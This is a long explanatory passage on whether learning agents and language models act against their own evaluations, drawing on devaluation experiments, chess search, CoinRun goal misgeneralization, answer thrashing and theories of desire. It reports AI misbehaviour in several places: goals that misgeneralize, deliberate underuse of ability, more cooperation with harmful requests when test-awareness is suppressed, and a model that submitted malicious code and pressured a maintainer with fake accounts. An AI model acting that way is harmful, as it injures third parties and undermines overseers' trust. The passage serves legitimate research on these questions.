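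Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, adds imagined experience to Q-learning. The agent records what followed each action. Between real steps, it picks a remembered action, looks up the result, and updates the stored value as if it had just acted. This maze has four actions to remember: two turns at the fork and a walk down each corridor. If the agent picks among them at random, it will need an average of 36 imagined steps to include nine left turns, after which it turns right without having made a wasted trip.

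| Wasted trips before the agent turns right | Food no longer needed | Food gone | Corridor diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reward Bases | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Dyna | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reinforcement learner needs extra memory or computation to adapt when its goal changes. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, Reward Bases stored 108 numbers and the successor representation stored 1,296. The two performed about equally well when the experimenters changed which object was valuable, and both beat an ordinary model-free learner. Reward Bases needs so little memory because someone has decided in advance which kinds of reward may change in value.

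The middle rows of the table also make the devaluation experiments on rats harder to interpret. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that these experiments changed only the reward, so a successor representation could produce the same results as looking ahead. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food may never have searched through the consequences of pressing. To find out whether it did, an experimenter would have to change the route to the food as well.

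None of the four learners acts against its own evaluation. Reward Bases holds several values but acts on their total. Dyna comes closer to acting against its evaluation. Just after the change, its stored value for turning left is still 10, although its records imply that the left corridor is worthless. But it ranks actions only by their stored values, which replay corrects.

### Devaluation tests for larger learners

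Researchers have run much the same test on far bigger learners. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, borrowed the idea from neuroscience. Their learner first trained in an environment with two end points, which gave rewards of 4 and 2. The experimenters then cut the larger reward to 1 and let the learner explore only the area around that end point, which had no way out. They then returned the learner to the whole environment and measured how much more training it needed before it reliably went to the other end point.

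This measure counts training steps, weighted by how often the learner still failed. In a small grid, Q-learning scored 39,520 and Sarsa, another model-free method, scored 14,920. A planner that recalculated all its values at every step scored 0, even when it had learned its model at a tenth of the usual speed, so a good score does not simply reflect fast learning. MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model, did better than Sarsa on a different task but fell short of the ideal.

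*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) found that having a model is not enough for an agent to adapt. It compared three simple planners that had learned the original task equally well. One updated the values of places picked at random, as Dyna does, and it adapted. The other two did not. The second updated only the value of the place it was in, so the change never affected its values for the rest of the grid. The third had a model that predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions assumed the agent would go on behaving as it had in training. Oddly, both failed planners earned less than model-free Sarsa, which kept going to the devalued end point and collecting its reward of 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

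Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, neural networks from 2019 and 2020 that learn a model from images and plan with it, but neither adapted. When DreamerV2 kept learning from its old experience, it continued to overestimate the value of the devalued target. When the experimenters cleared that experience, it learned the target's new value but forgot what it had learned about the rest of the environment.

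Later papers showed how to avoid these failures. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) got DreamerV2 to adapt by discarding old experience only near where new experience had arrived. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) changed the model instead, and again the unmodified agents failed. So the early failures came from how these systems stored and updated what they had learned, and don't show that large networks inevitably keep pursuing old rewards.

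### A policy and a search that disagree

Game-playing systems in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero do contain more than one evaluation. A neural network looks at a position and produces a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. A search then tries out continuations. At each step it explores the move with the highest score:

Score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

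Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the policy's probability for it. N is the number of continuations explored so far, n is the number that began with that move, and c sets how much the policy matters. The second term shrinks as the search explores a move, so the search depends mostly on the policy early and on Q later. When the search ends, the system plays the move it has explored most.

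Suppose the policy gives 0.8 to capturing a pawn and 0.2 to a quiet move, but the capture allows a strong reply. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Q is −0.2 for the capture and 0.1 for the quiet move, and c is 1.5. (A real Q changes during the search. Holding it fixed keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Continuations explored | Starting with the capture | Starting with the quiet move |
|---|---|---|
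| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | about 34 | about 66 |
| 1,000 | about 121 | about 879 |

The quiet move overtakes the capture after about 32 continuations. A system that stopped after four would play the capture, even though its running estimates already rated the quiet move higher. In a thin sense, it would be acting against its own evaluation. The design is reasonable, though, because an estimate based on one or two continuations is usually worse than the policy's initial ranking.

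Search can make a network play much better. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) rated one network at 1,658 when it played the policy's choice and at 3,251 when it searched 100,000 continuations per move. (Ratings in the low 3,000s are well beyond any human player.) The network's preferred move can keep changing long into the search. Its choice after 600 continuations matched its choice after 10,000 in only 72.4 per cent of positions.

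*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) compares the moves that the network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, would have chosen at each of its layers. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output, where a quieter move usually replaced it. Most of these winning moves gave up material for an attack.

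In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the policy's choice. The policy learns by imitating the results of search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it picked the winning move 99.4 per cent of the time. So the training objective did not favour the quiet move. They suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safety, which helps in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it loses a win. When they altered the network's activity to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

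These percentages don't measure how often the network errs in play, because Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles that it got wrong. The conflict is also less direct than it sounds. The policy picks a move from the current position. The value output could have given a better verdict, but only by being run on the position after each move, which had not happened when the policy chose.

When a system's policy and value output disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found the opposite error in AlphaZero systems trained on noughts and crosses. In some positions the policy picked the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. They trace this to the training objective, which penalises errors in the policy and the value but never requires the two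 to agree.

The researchers measured the gap by comparing the system's move probabilities with those its value estimates alone would give, on a scale where 0 means identical. The gap averaged 1.41 in a four-by-four version of noughts and crosses and 0.975 in Connect Four. Both averages describe bad cases, because the researchers picked endgames where the value estimates were badly wrong. Making the system choose some of its moves by value during training cut the gap by 76 per cent in noughts and crosses and 56.5 per cent in Connect Four. Without that change, a system could play perfectly with search and still have a policy and a value that contradicted each other.

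### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known artificial agent with the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to run and jump past obstacles to a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than its training reward.

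Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent.

The failure was fairly easy to reduce in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) had some success in grid mazes with a more general remedy, which concentrates training on the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below what it could have been. All three remedies depend on training that includes,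 or can generate, situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

The CoinRun agent may have a habit that no longer serves its purpose, in which seeing a level triggers running to the right, whatever is there. Or it may be competently pursuing a different goal, such as reaching the end. To formalise the difference, Langosco and colleagues asked whether a path is more probable if it came from an agent seeking some goal or from a fixed set of responses. They tried this in a small grid with paths they had constructed. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path that reliably reached the goal's old location was goal-seeking, and 0.0674 for a memorised route that failed when the starting point moved.

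This separates a pursued goal from a memorised route, but a habit can be more flexible than a route. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would get an agent through most CoinRun levels. A better test is a level where the agent must first run a long way left to reach the right-hand end. An agent with a habit of running right should get stuck, like the dogs that ran straight at food behind a fence. In another experiment, which comes close to this test, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese. The agents still went to the corner, although the walls were different in every maze. Moving up and to the right would not have been enough to get them there, so the evidence that they had a goal is stronger than in CoinRun.

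Even so, an agent could have learned a good response to every layout and go on producing those responses whatever the corner was worth. Outcome devaluation would test for this. The experimenter would penalise the agent for reaching the corner, but only on trials that start beside it, and then start the agent far away. If it now avoids the corner, its choice of route depends on what the corner is worth. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent had not just become worse at mazes, since retraining a network on nearby squares can alter its behaviour everywhere. Langosco and colleagues moved the reward but did not change what the old location was worth, so their results do not settle whether the agent's route depended on that worth.

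Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give each reading some support. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them to reach a second object. They tested the agents with pairs of objects in 276 kinds of maze. Giving each object a single score correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often for 89.73 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. That looks more like a set of preferences than a set of reflexes. But features of the first object kept some of their attraction after training on the second, even when the second object did not share them. An agent can therefore have a coherent preference that comes partly from a goal it is no longer trained to pursue.

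The CoinRun agent does not act against its own desire on either reading. If it has a habit, it may no longer have a desire for the coin that could oppose the habit, and if it has a different goal, it is doing what it wants. The only sign of internal conflict comes from the agent's critic, a value estimate that guides the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin made no clear difference to those values. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place its critic valued most. But the critic affects behaviour only through training, so of the agent's two evaluations, only the policy's could influence what it did during the test.

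### What artificial "wanting" would require

For an agent to show "wanting", a cue would have to become more attractive and change the agent's choices, while the agent's prediction of what it will get stays the same. An outdated value or a leftover goal is not enough by itself.

Learners with a drug-like reward do not meet this condition. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), simulated agents could eat healthy seeds or drugs that gave a surge of reward. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds and scored worse than agents that had never encountered the drug. But the drug inflated the reward itself, so an agent that chose it was following its reward predictions.

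Models of hunger do not separate the attraction of food from its expected benefit either. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020), present need multiplies both the pull of food and the benefit the agent expects from it. The same is true of Reward Bases.

Such a gap could arise in the chess search, because its score adds a policy term to an estimate of value, and a programmer can change one without the other. In the earlier example, suppose something about the capture multiplies its policy term by 4, while its value stays at −0.2 and the quiet move's stays at 0.1. The capture now gets about 88 of the first 100 continuations instead of 34, and the system plays it if the search stops there. After 1,000 continuations, the quiet move narrowly leads again, by about 524 to 476. The larger policy term would therefore change the system's choice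 only in short searches. To resemble "wanting" more closely, the multiplier would have to depend on a particular cue and rise and fall with the agent's internal state, as κ does.

Another possible route is to alter a network's internal activity. Sandmann and colleagues did this in the chess network Leela, which changed the policy's choices without retraining. But Leela's policy and value outputs share the altered layers, so the predicted values may also have changed.

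An experimenter could check by reading the value output before and after the change, which nobody could do with the rats given amphetamine.

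## Language models that act against their stated conclusions

A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, so an observer can compare its written conclusion with its choice. The conclusion could supply the second evaluation that a purely model-free learner lacks, but only if it reflects something that influences the choice. Language models first learn to predict the next word in human writing, which contains many complaints from people who broke their own resolutions. A model might therefore describe inner conflict convincingly without having any.

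### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a failure during training that the company calls answer thrashing. In one example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly and correctly calculated that the area was 24 square centimetres, but then wrote 48. It noticed the mistake, tried again, wrote 48 again and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It finally derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its answer.

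Part of the training rewarded the model for answers that matched a stored solution. The stored solution to this problem was wrong, so the model had earned more reward for writing 48.

Anthropic also traced the written "48" back through the features that contributed to it, a feature being a pattern of internal activity that stands for something recognisable. This led to a "say 48" feature that was already active when the model read the problem statement. A second tool, which puts a model's internal activity into words, produced a description of a familiar geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. The wrong answer was apparently available before the model had calculated anything.

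A simple calculation shows how the model could keep getting the working right and the answer wrong. It gives each possible next word a score and picks by chance, weighted toward higher scores. If 24 and 48 are the only candidates,

Chance of writing 48 = 1 / (1 + e^(score of 24 − score of 48))

Suppose memory of the problem gives 48 a score of 4 everywhere. Just after "(−12)(−2) =", the arithmetic gives 24 a score of 6, so the chance of writing 48 is 12 per cent. On the answer line, with the arithmetic further back, 24 scores only 3, and the chance of writing 48 rises to 73 per cent. (The scores are invented.)

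Thrashing can have causes other than a wrong reward. In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports thrashing over variable names in code, and now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause it. This resembles the dispute over whether habits come from reward or from repetition. Thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, and the model usually recovers, though it occasionally gives up and returns something like an empty list.

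Thrashing closely resembles an action slip that a person catches midway, since the model's repeated corrections suggest that it is comparing what it wrote with what it was trying to write. The statement "the area is 24" expresses a belief, not a desire, but the model's repeated attempts to replace 48 with 24 are some evidence that it aims to give the answer it calculated. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept trying when nothing in its earlier text had announced that aim, since a model tends to continue as it began.

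The model's exasperated remarks are weaker evidence than the internal measurements. It blamed possessed fingers, which it doesn't have, so it presumably learned the complaint from people. Over 40 episodes in Mythos Preview, activity associated with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high and fell back once the model recovered. Activity associated with calm did the reverse. So the network registers the error in some way for as long as the error lasts. These measurements don't show whether the model feels anything, and in Opus 4.6 a feature for panic and anxiety was also active during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress.

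In an interview, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as "a conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the copies it interviewed, so the remark may be an intelligent comment on a written description. It is weak evidence of what happened in training.

### Calculating the best button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a quieter mismatch in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models played a game with several buttons, each with an unknown average payoff, and had 50 presses to earn as much as they could. A good player has to try enough buttons to find the best one without wasting too many presses. One standard method gives each button a score:

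Score = average reward so far + c · √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and c sets how strongly the method favours exploring. The second term is large for buttons the player has rarely tried, and the method chooses any untried button first. Suppose c is 1 and the player has pressed red 20 times for an average of 0.5, blue twice for an average of 0.3, and yellow never. Red scores 0.89 and blue 1.54, but the method chooses yellow because it is untried.

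The researchers asked the largest model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the top button correctly 87 per cent of the time. Yet when its calculation was right, it pressed the top button in only 21 per cent of cases, and in 58 per cent it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, which would be blue in the example. (The paper's introduction puts the second figure at 64 per cent. If the 21 and 58 are shares of all choices, as the 87 is, the model followed its correct calculations about 24 per cent of the time.)

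Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap, but the model knew only what a particular method recommended. A person can work out what a diet allows for lunch without wanting to follow the diet. The goal of the button game was to earn as much as possible, and pressing a button that has paid well is still a way to pursue that goal, though a short-sighted one. The calculation is therefore poor evidence that the model desired to press yellow.

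When the researchers had the largest model try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the standard method. This suggests that its main problem was leaving some buttons untried, since a general disconnection between reasoning and action should have made its later choices worse too.

Training on the game's rewards raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from about 50 to 70 per cent. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models but measured the 87 and 21 per cent in the largest, so these gains are only indirect evidence that training closes the gap. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

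### Measuring the gap from inside

A newer study tried to measure the mismatch without relying on what a model writes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs by training simple classifiers to read its position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. They estimated its values by finding the numbers for each position that best predicted its moves. Then they calculated

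Gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

Suppose the model's activity implies an 80 per cent chance that it is in square A and a 20 per cent chance that it is in square B. Going up leads to a position worth 5 if the model is in A and 1 if it is in B. Going left leads to one worth 2 if it is in A and 4 if it is in B. The expected value is 4.2 for going up and 2.4 for going left, so the gap is 1.8 if the model goes left.

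Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Better knowledge of the maze does not explain the improvement, because the classifiers could place the model within one square of its true position 96 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 61 per cent after.

The weak point is the estimated values, which predicted 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after. Guessing among the four possible moves would be right about 25 per cent of the time. Values that barely predict what a model does before it reasons are little help in judging whether it is acting against them. They are also estimated from the model's own moves, so a large gap means that a move was out of line with the model's other moves, which could be a slip or just an inconsistency. Because the researchers fitted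 the values separately before and after reasoning, the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose that direction. The researchers got these reports by asking separate questions, so the model may not have reached the same conclusion when it chose.

The study also suggests that some written conclusions may report a choice the model has already made. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled already, typically more than 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) earlier. The written reasoning still affects the choice, since the model's choice followed reasoning from a different decision when the researchers supplied it.

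### Falling short of a goal, or clinging to one

People who do a job badly may lack the skill or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

(Actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would take several and average them. Suppose there are five blocks, and two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, while the two tallest make one of 17.5. A model that could identify the tallest two but built towers averaging 16.5 centimetres would score 0.6, because it gained 1.5 of the 2.5 centimetres it could have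 gained over picking at random.

To test each model's ability, the researchers also asked it to measure a single block and nothing else. Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Encouraging prompts helped a little.

Everitt and colleagues compare this to slacking off. But a model that measures too little has not concluded that it should measure more, so its behavior does not contradict anything it has said. Combining several steps may also be a separate ability, which tests of the individual steps would miss. A model without that ability would score badly however strongly it was directed at the goal.

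The opposite failure is to pursue a goal for too long. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net holds one kind of animal, and switching to another kind throws away the catch so far. The number of each animal available keeps changing, so abandoning a half-full net is often worthwhile.

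The researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to carry on. The ideal is 0, and a higher number means a more stubborn player.

| Player | Advantage needed before switching | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |

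Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not in the table because it hardly ever switched. It kept its first choice of animal in 30 of its 40 games and switched once in each of the other ten.

The same model also repeated itself where it had nothing to lose by changing. In a game about brewing potions, it chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93 per cent of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7 per cent of turns. People repeated their choice 54 per cent of the time. A general tendency to repeat whatever is already in the text would explain both this and the earlier result, which could otherwise look like a refusal to write off a loss. Schmied and colleagues saw an extreme form of this tendency in their smallest model. When a record of earlier presses contained many repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the button's reward.

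Molinaro and colleagues did not ask the models whether switching would be better. Without that judgement, the fishing game shows that the models played poorly, but not that they acted against their own conclusions. Researchers could easily ask the question during the game.

### Answers to a separate question

A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices. Eleos AI Research tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic published the findings. The model gave consistent answers about which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks these answers only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

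The model may have misreported the desires that its choices reveal, or it may have reported them correctly and passed up what it wanted. A less dramatic explanation is that describing one's preferences and picking a task are different kinds of text, and training doesn't guarantee that a model learns to make them agree.

Eleos got a clearer result with cheerful corporate text. The model wrote it without protest when told to, but often declined when told that the user didn't care whether the task got done. It did not decline other mundane tasks under the same condition. Its refusals revealed a reluctance that obedience had hidden, and they are better evidence of a preference than a report alone. Writing the text on request need not go against the model's desires overall, just as an employee can do a task they dislike without acting against their desires overall.

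The UK AI Security Institute reported the most serious mismatch. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in October that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet the model often said that attacking would be harmful when the institute asked it separately.

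That answer shows that the model could recognise the harm, but not that it had judged the attack wrong, or not worth making, while it was attacking. The question may have prompted a moral assessment that the task did not. Someone can also agree that an act is harmful and do it anyway because it serves their purpose, but then they are acting on one of their desires, not against all of them. A stronger test would be to ask the model for its verdict on the attack during the task and see whether it then goes ahead.

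### Fixations imposed from outside

Experimenters can also give a model a fixation directly. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

This is an example of steering, in which researchers alter a model's activity while it runs:

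h ← h + s · v

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the network's activity at some point, v is a pattern to add, and s sets how strongly to add it. A negative s suppresses the pattern. One way to find v is to record the activity that two contrasting texts produce and subtract one recording from the other.

Steering comes closer to artificial "wanting" than anything in the reward-based learners, because it can make a subject intrude on a model's answers without any new experience of reward. But the steered feature stays turned up whatever the conversation is about, whereas "wanting" surges at a cue. Steering could also change the model's judgement along with its behaviour. If a steered model says that the bridge is the best topic for a love story and then writes about the bridge, it is following its stated conclusion. It would be acting against its conclusion only if it judged the bridge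 irrelevant and still could not leave it out.

Even then, an experimenter would have to show that steering had not simply damaged the model. A suitable control is to suppress random patterns as well, as Anthropic did when it suppressed patterns in Opus 4.6 related to being tested. Suppressing one of the test-related patterns moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, while suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects. The suppression was about as strong as it could be without producing garbled or strange text.

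Sometimes a model's choices hardly respond to such changes. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues could redirect the model by replacing its written reasoning, but editing its internal activity during the reasoning gave them only limited control over its moves. The edits may simply have missed the activity that determined its choices, since a classifier can read a belief from a pattern that the model doesn't use. To show that the model resisted the edits, researchers would need to find a process that detects and corrects them, and then show that the edits have more effect when they disable that process.

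### Chatbots at a slot machine

One study described language models as addicted. Researchers had chatbots play a slot machine on which players lose money on average, and let them choose how much to bet. They looked for signs seen in human gamblers, including the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence or predict a random outcome.

On a machine like this, larger bets lose more money on average. If it pays back 90 pence for each pound, a £10 bet loses £1 on average and a £50 bet loses £5. A chatbot aiming only to have as much money as possible should therefore stop betting. If it continues, it may think that the machine will eventually pay, so the betting alone does not show that it is acting against its own conclusion. To show that, it would have to work out that each bet loses money on average, give no other reason for playing, and bet anyway.

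Schulz and Scheuber point out that half of the prompts included a suggestion that the machine might have hidden patterns. The reasoning they scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts. A chatbot that then looks for a pattern is following that suggestion, and it might do the same in any other puzzle.

The other half of the prompts avoid this problem but leave a deeper one. Models are trained on many stories about gamblers who raise their bets after a loss. A model given a record of bets and losses could raise its bets because it is continuing such a story, without any urge, stored value or habit of gambling.

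### What would count as the same process

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for deciding whether we can learn about a human psychiatric process from a machine's state. Something in the machine's history must have caused the state. A process shared with people should be the only explanation for it. And the results must fit one theory of the human process better than competing theories.

Researchers can establish the cause more easily in a language model than in a patient, because they can copy the model exactly. They can put one copy through a losing streak and not the other, then start a new conversation. A change that came only from the text of the earlier conversation will disappear, while a change that training made to the network will remain.

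Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing whether a model is just continuing a text by asking models from other developers to predict the result from the same text. They tried this on an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other companies predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person who had read the texts. The original result is therefore consistent with either a state like anxiety or a plausible continuation of the text. In a similar experiment by another group, a mindfulness text more than halved the emotion ratings even of models that had read nothing upsetting.

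When training has changed the network itself, other models have no text from which to predict its behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which has read about the training but has not undergone it. If the told copy behaves the same way, a description was enough to produce the behaviour.

These tests are deliberately strict. People become anxious after reading about an ambush, so a machine that really shared the process would also behave predictably and would not stand out. Schulz and Scheuber accept this and say that a successful prediction leaves the question open.

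They applied the criteria to 43 published studies.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history caused the change | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Other explanations ruled out | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| One human theory fits better than its rivals | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The second criterion did not apply to one study. No study of a model trained on text tested whether the model was merely continuing patterns from its training text. In 12 of the 13 contradicted cases, a description, an instruction or a change in the wording was enough to produce at least part of the effect. Only three studies compared a named theory with its rivals, and none was conclusive.

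Two language models classified the 43 states using rules the researchers wrote. They agreed on 41, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. The sample includes a study by Schulz and Scheuber themselves, which they rate as untested on the question of continuing text.

Answer thrashing meets the second criterion better than the slot machine does. Human writing could teach a model to complain about its fingers, but it would not teach it to write 48 for this particular triangle. The reward for the wrong answer explains that number. To test this explanation, one could use a copy of the model that has only read that 48 once earned a reward. If the copy also keeps writing 48 against its own arithmetic, the description is enough to produce the behavior. If it writes 24 without difficulty, the training did something more.

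The criteria are also stricter than necessary for identifying action against desire, because a machine could act against its own evaluation of its options through a mechanism with no human counterpart.

### A devaluation experiment for a language model

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment on compulsion to show how a machine could help decide between theories about humans. The experiment addresses the dispute over whether people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unusually strong habits or unusually weak goal-directed control.

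The experimenters would reward an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make one of the rewards worthless, either by telling the agent that it no longer has value or by setting it to zero in a separate phase. The agent would get no feedback in the final test, for the same reason that rats get no pellets. The first two rows below adapt the theories' predictions about patients to the agent, and the third adds a test that researchers could not run on patients.

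| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent persists after both | It persists only after long training |
| Ask what each response earns | It knows less than it should | It knows |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | It still persists | It stops |

The last test matters most for a language model, because a model trained on text about habits could produce the results in the first two rows by imitation. Silencing a pathway changes the network but not the input text, so the text gives the model nothing new to imitate.

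It may also be the hardest test to carry out, because a network need not have separate parts for habits and goals. If experimenters can't find a distinct pathway, they can use only the two tests that a model could pass by imitation. The experiment also wouldn't show whether a habit stores a value or only reflects repetition, since Schulz and Scheuber expect both kinds of habit to give the results in the right-hand column.

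The "say 48" feature is a candidate pathway for answer thrashing. If researchers suppressed it and the model then wrote 24, the feature would be the cause of the slip, and the model's calculation would be able to control its answer. They could also change the lengths in the problem so that the correct area was 30. If the model worked out 30 and still wrote 48, it would be responding to how the problem looked, regardless of the answer it had calculated.

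## Which cases go against what the agent desires

A rat that chews an electrified rod and a driver who forgets the fish both seem to act against what they want. Whether they really do depends on what a desire is. The working definition so far is that an agent desires the outcomes it would pursue given how it currently evaluates them. Philosophers have rival theories of desire, which imply different answers in some of the cases.

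### Five accounts of desire

According to the most widely held theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) separates desire from belief by what happens when a person sees that something is not so. Someone who believes the kettle is on tends to lose that belief on seeing that it is off, while someone who wants it on keeps the desire and is disposed to switch it on. The encyclopedia's definition excludes tics because it mentions belief. A person who stutters is disposed to stutter, but not because they believe it will achieve anything.

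A second theory, which Smithies defends in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. One of Smithies's arguments uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees, but not to hear anything. Nothing about a working radio appeals to him, and his condition gives him no reason to turn one on. Smithies concludes that the man is motivated to turn on radios without desiring to. Robert Stalnaker, who treats desire as nothing more than motivation, would have to say that the man does desire it.

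In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) lists learning as the third main candidate for the essence of desire. On Schroeder's own theory, an agent desires something if its representation of that thing drives reward-based learning. Action and pleasure are common effects of desire, but a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires, which many people find hard to accept.

Other philosophers say that to desire something is for it to seem good. Dennis Stampe distinguishes this from judging it good. Something can seem good to a person who doesn't judge it good, much as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. T. M. Scanlon describes a related kind of desire, in which the thought of something keeps coming back in a favourable light and draws the person's attention to apparent reasons for it.

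Finally, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defends a requirement that Heyes and Dickinson first proposed in 1990. They argue that we should explain an animal's action by a desire only if experiments show that the animal acts because it desires an outcome and believes the action will bring it about. In practice, the action should change when the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing it. This is more a test for when to attribute desires to an animal than a theory of what desires are, and they accept that an animal can fail it for other reasons.

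### The verdicts

An agent may act with its desires, or it may be divided and follow one desire at the expense of another. If no desire motivates the action, the agent acts against desire when the action frustrates one of its desires, and without desire when it does not.

| Case | Disposition to act | Pleasure | Learning | Seeming good | Heyes and Dickinson's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock rod | Divided | Against | Unclear | Against | Untested |
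| Salt lever | With | With | With | With | Without |
| Pecking that cancels food | Against | Against | Against | Against | Without |
| Overtrained lever press | Without | Without | Without | Without | Without |
| Driving past the fish shop | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Relapse through an urge | Divided | Divided or against | Divided | Divided or against | Unclear |

Gnawing the salt lever does not count as acting against desire under any theory. The rat has disliked salt all its life, but by the time it gnaws the lever, it needs salt and makes liking movements. The gnawing fails Heyes and Dickinson's test only because it is not based on a belief that gnawing brings salt.

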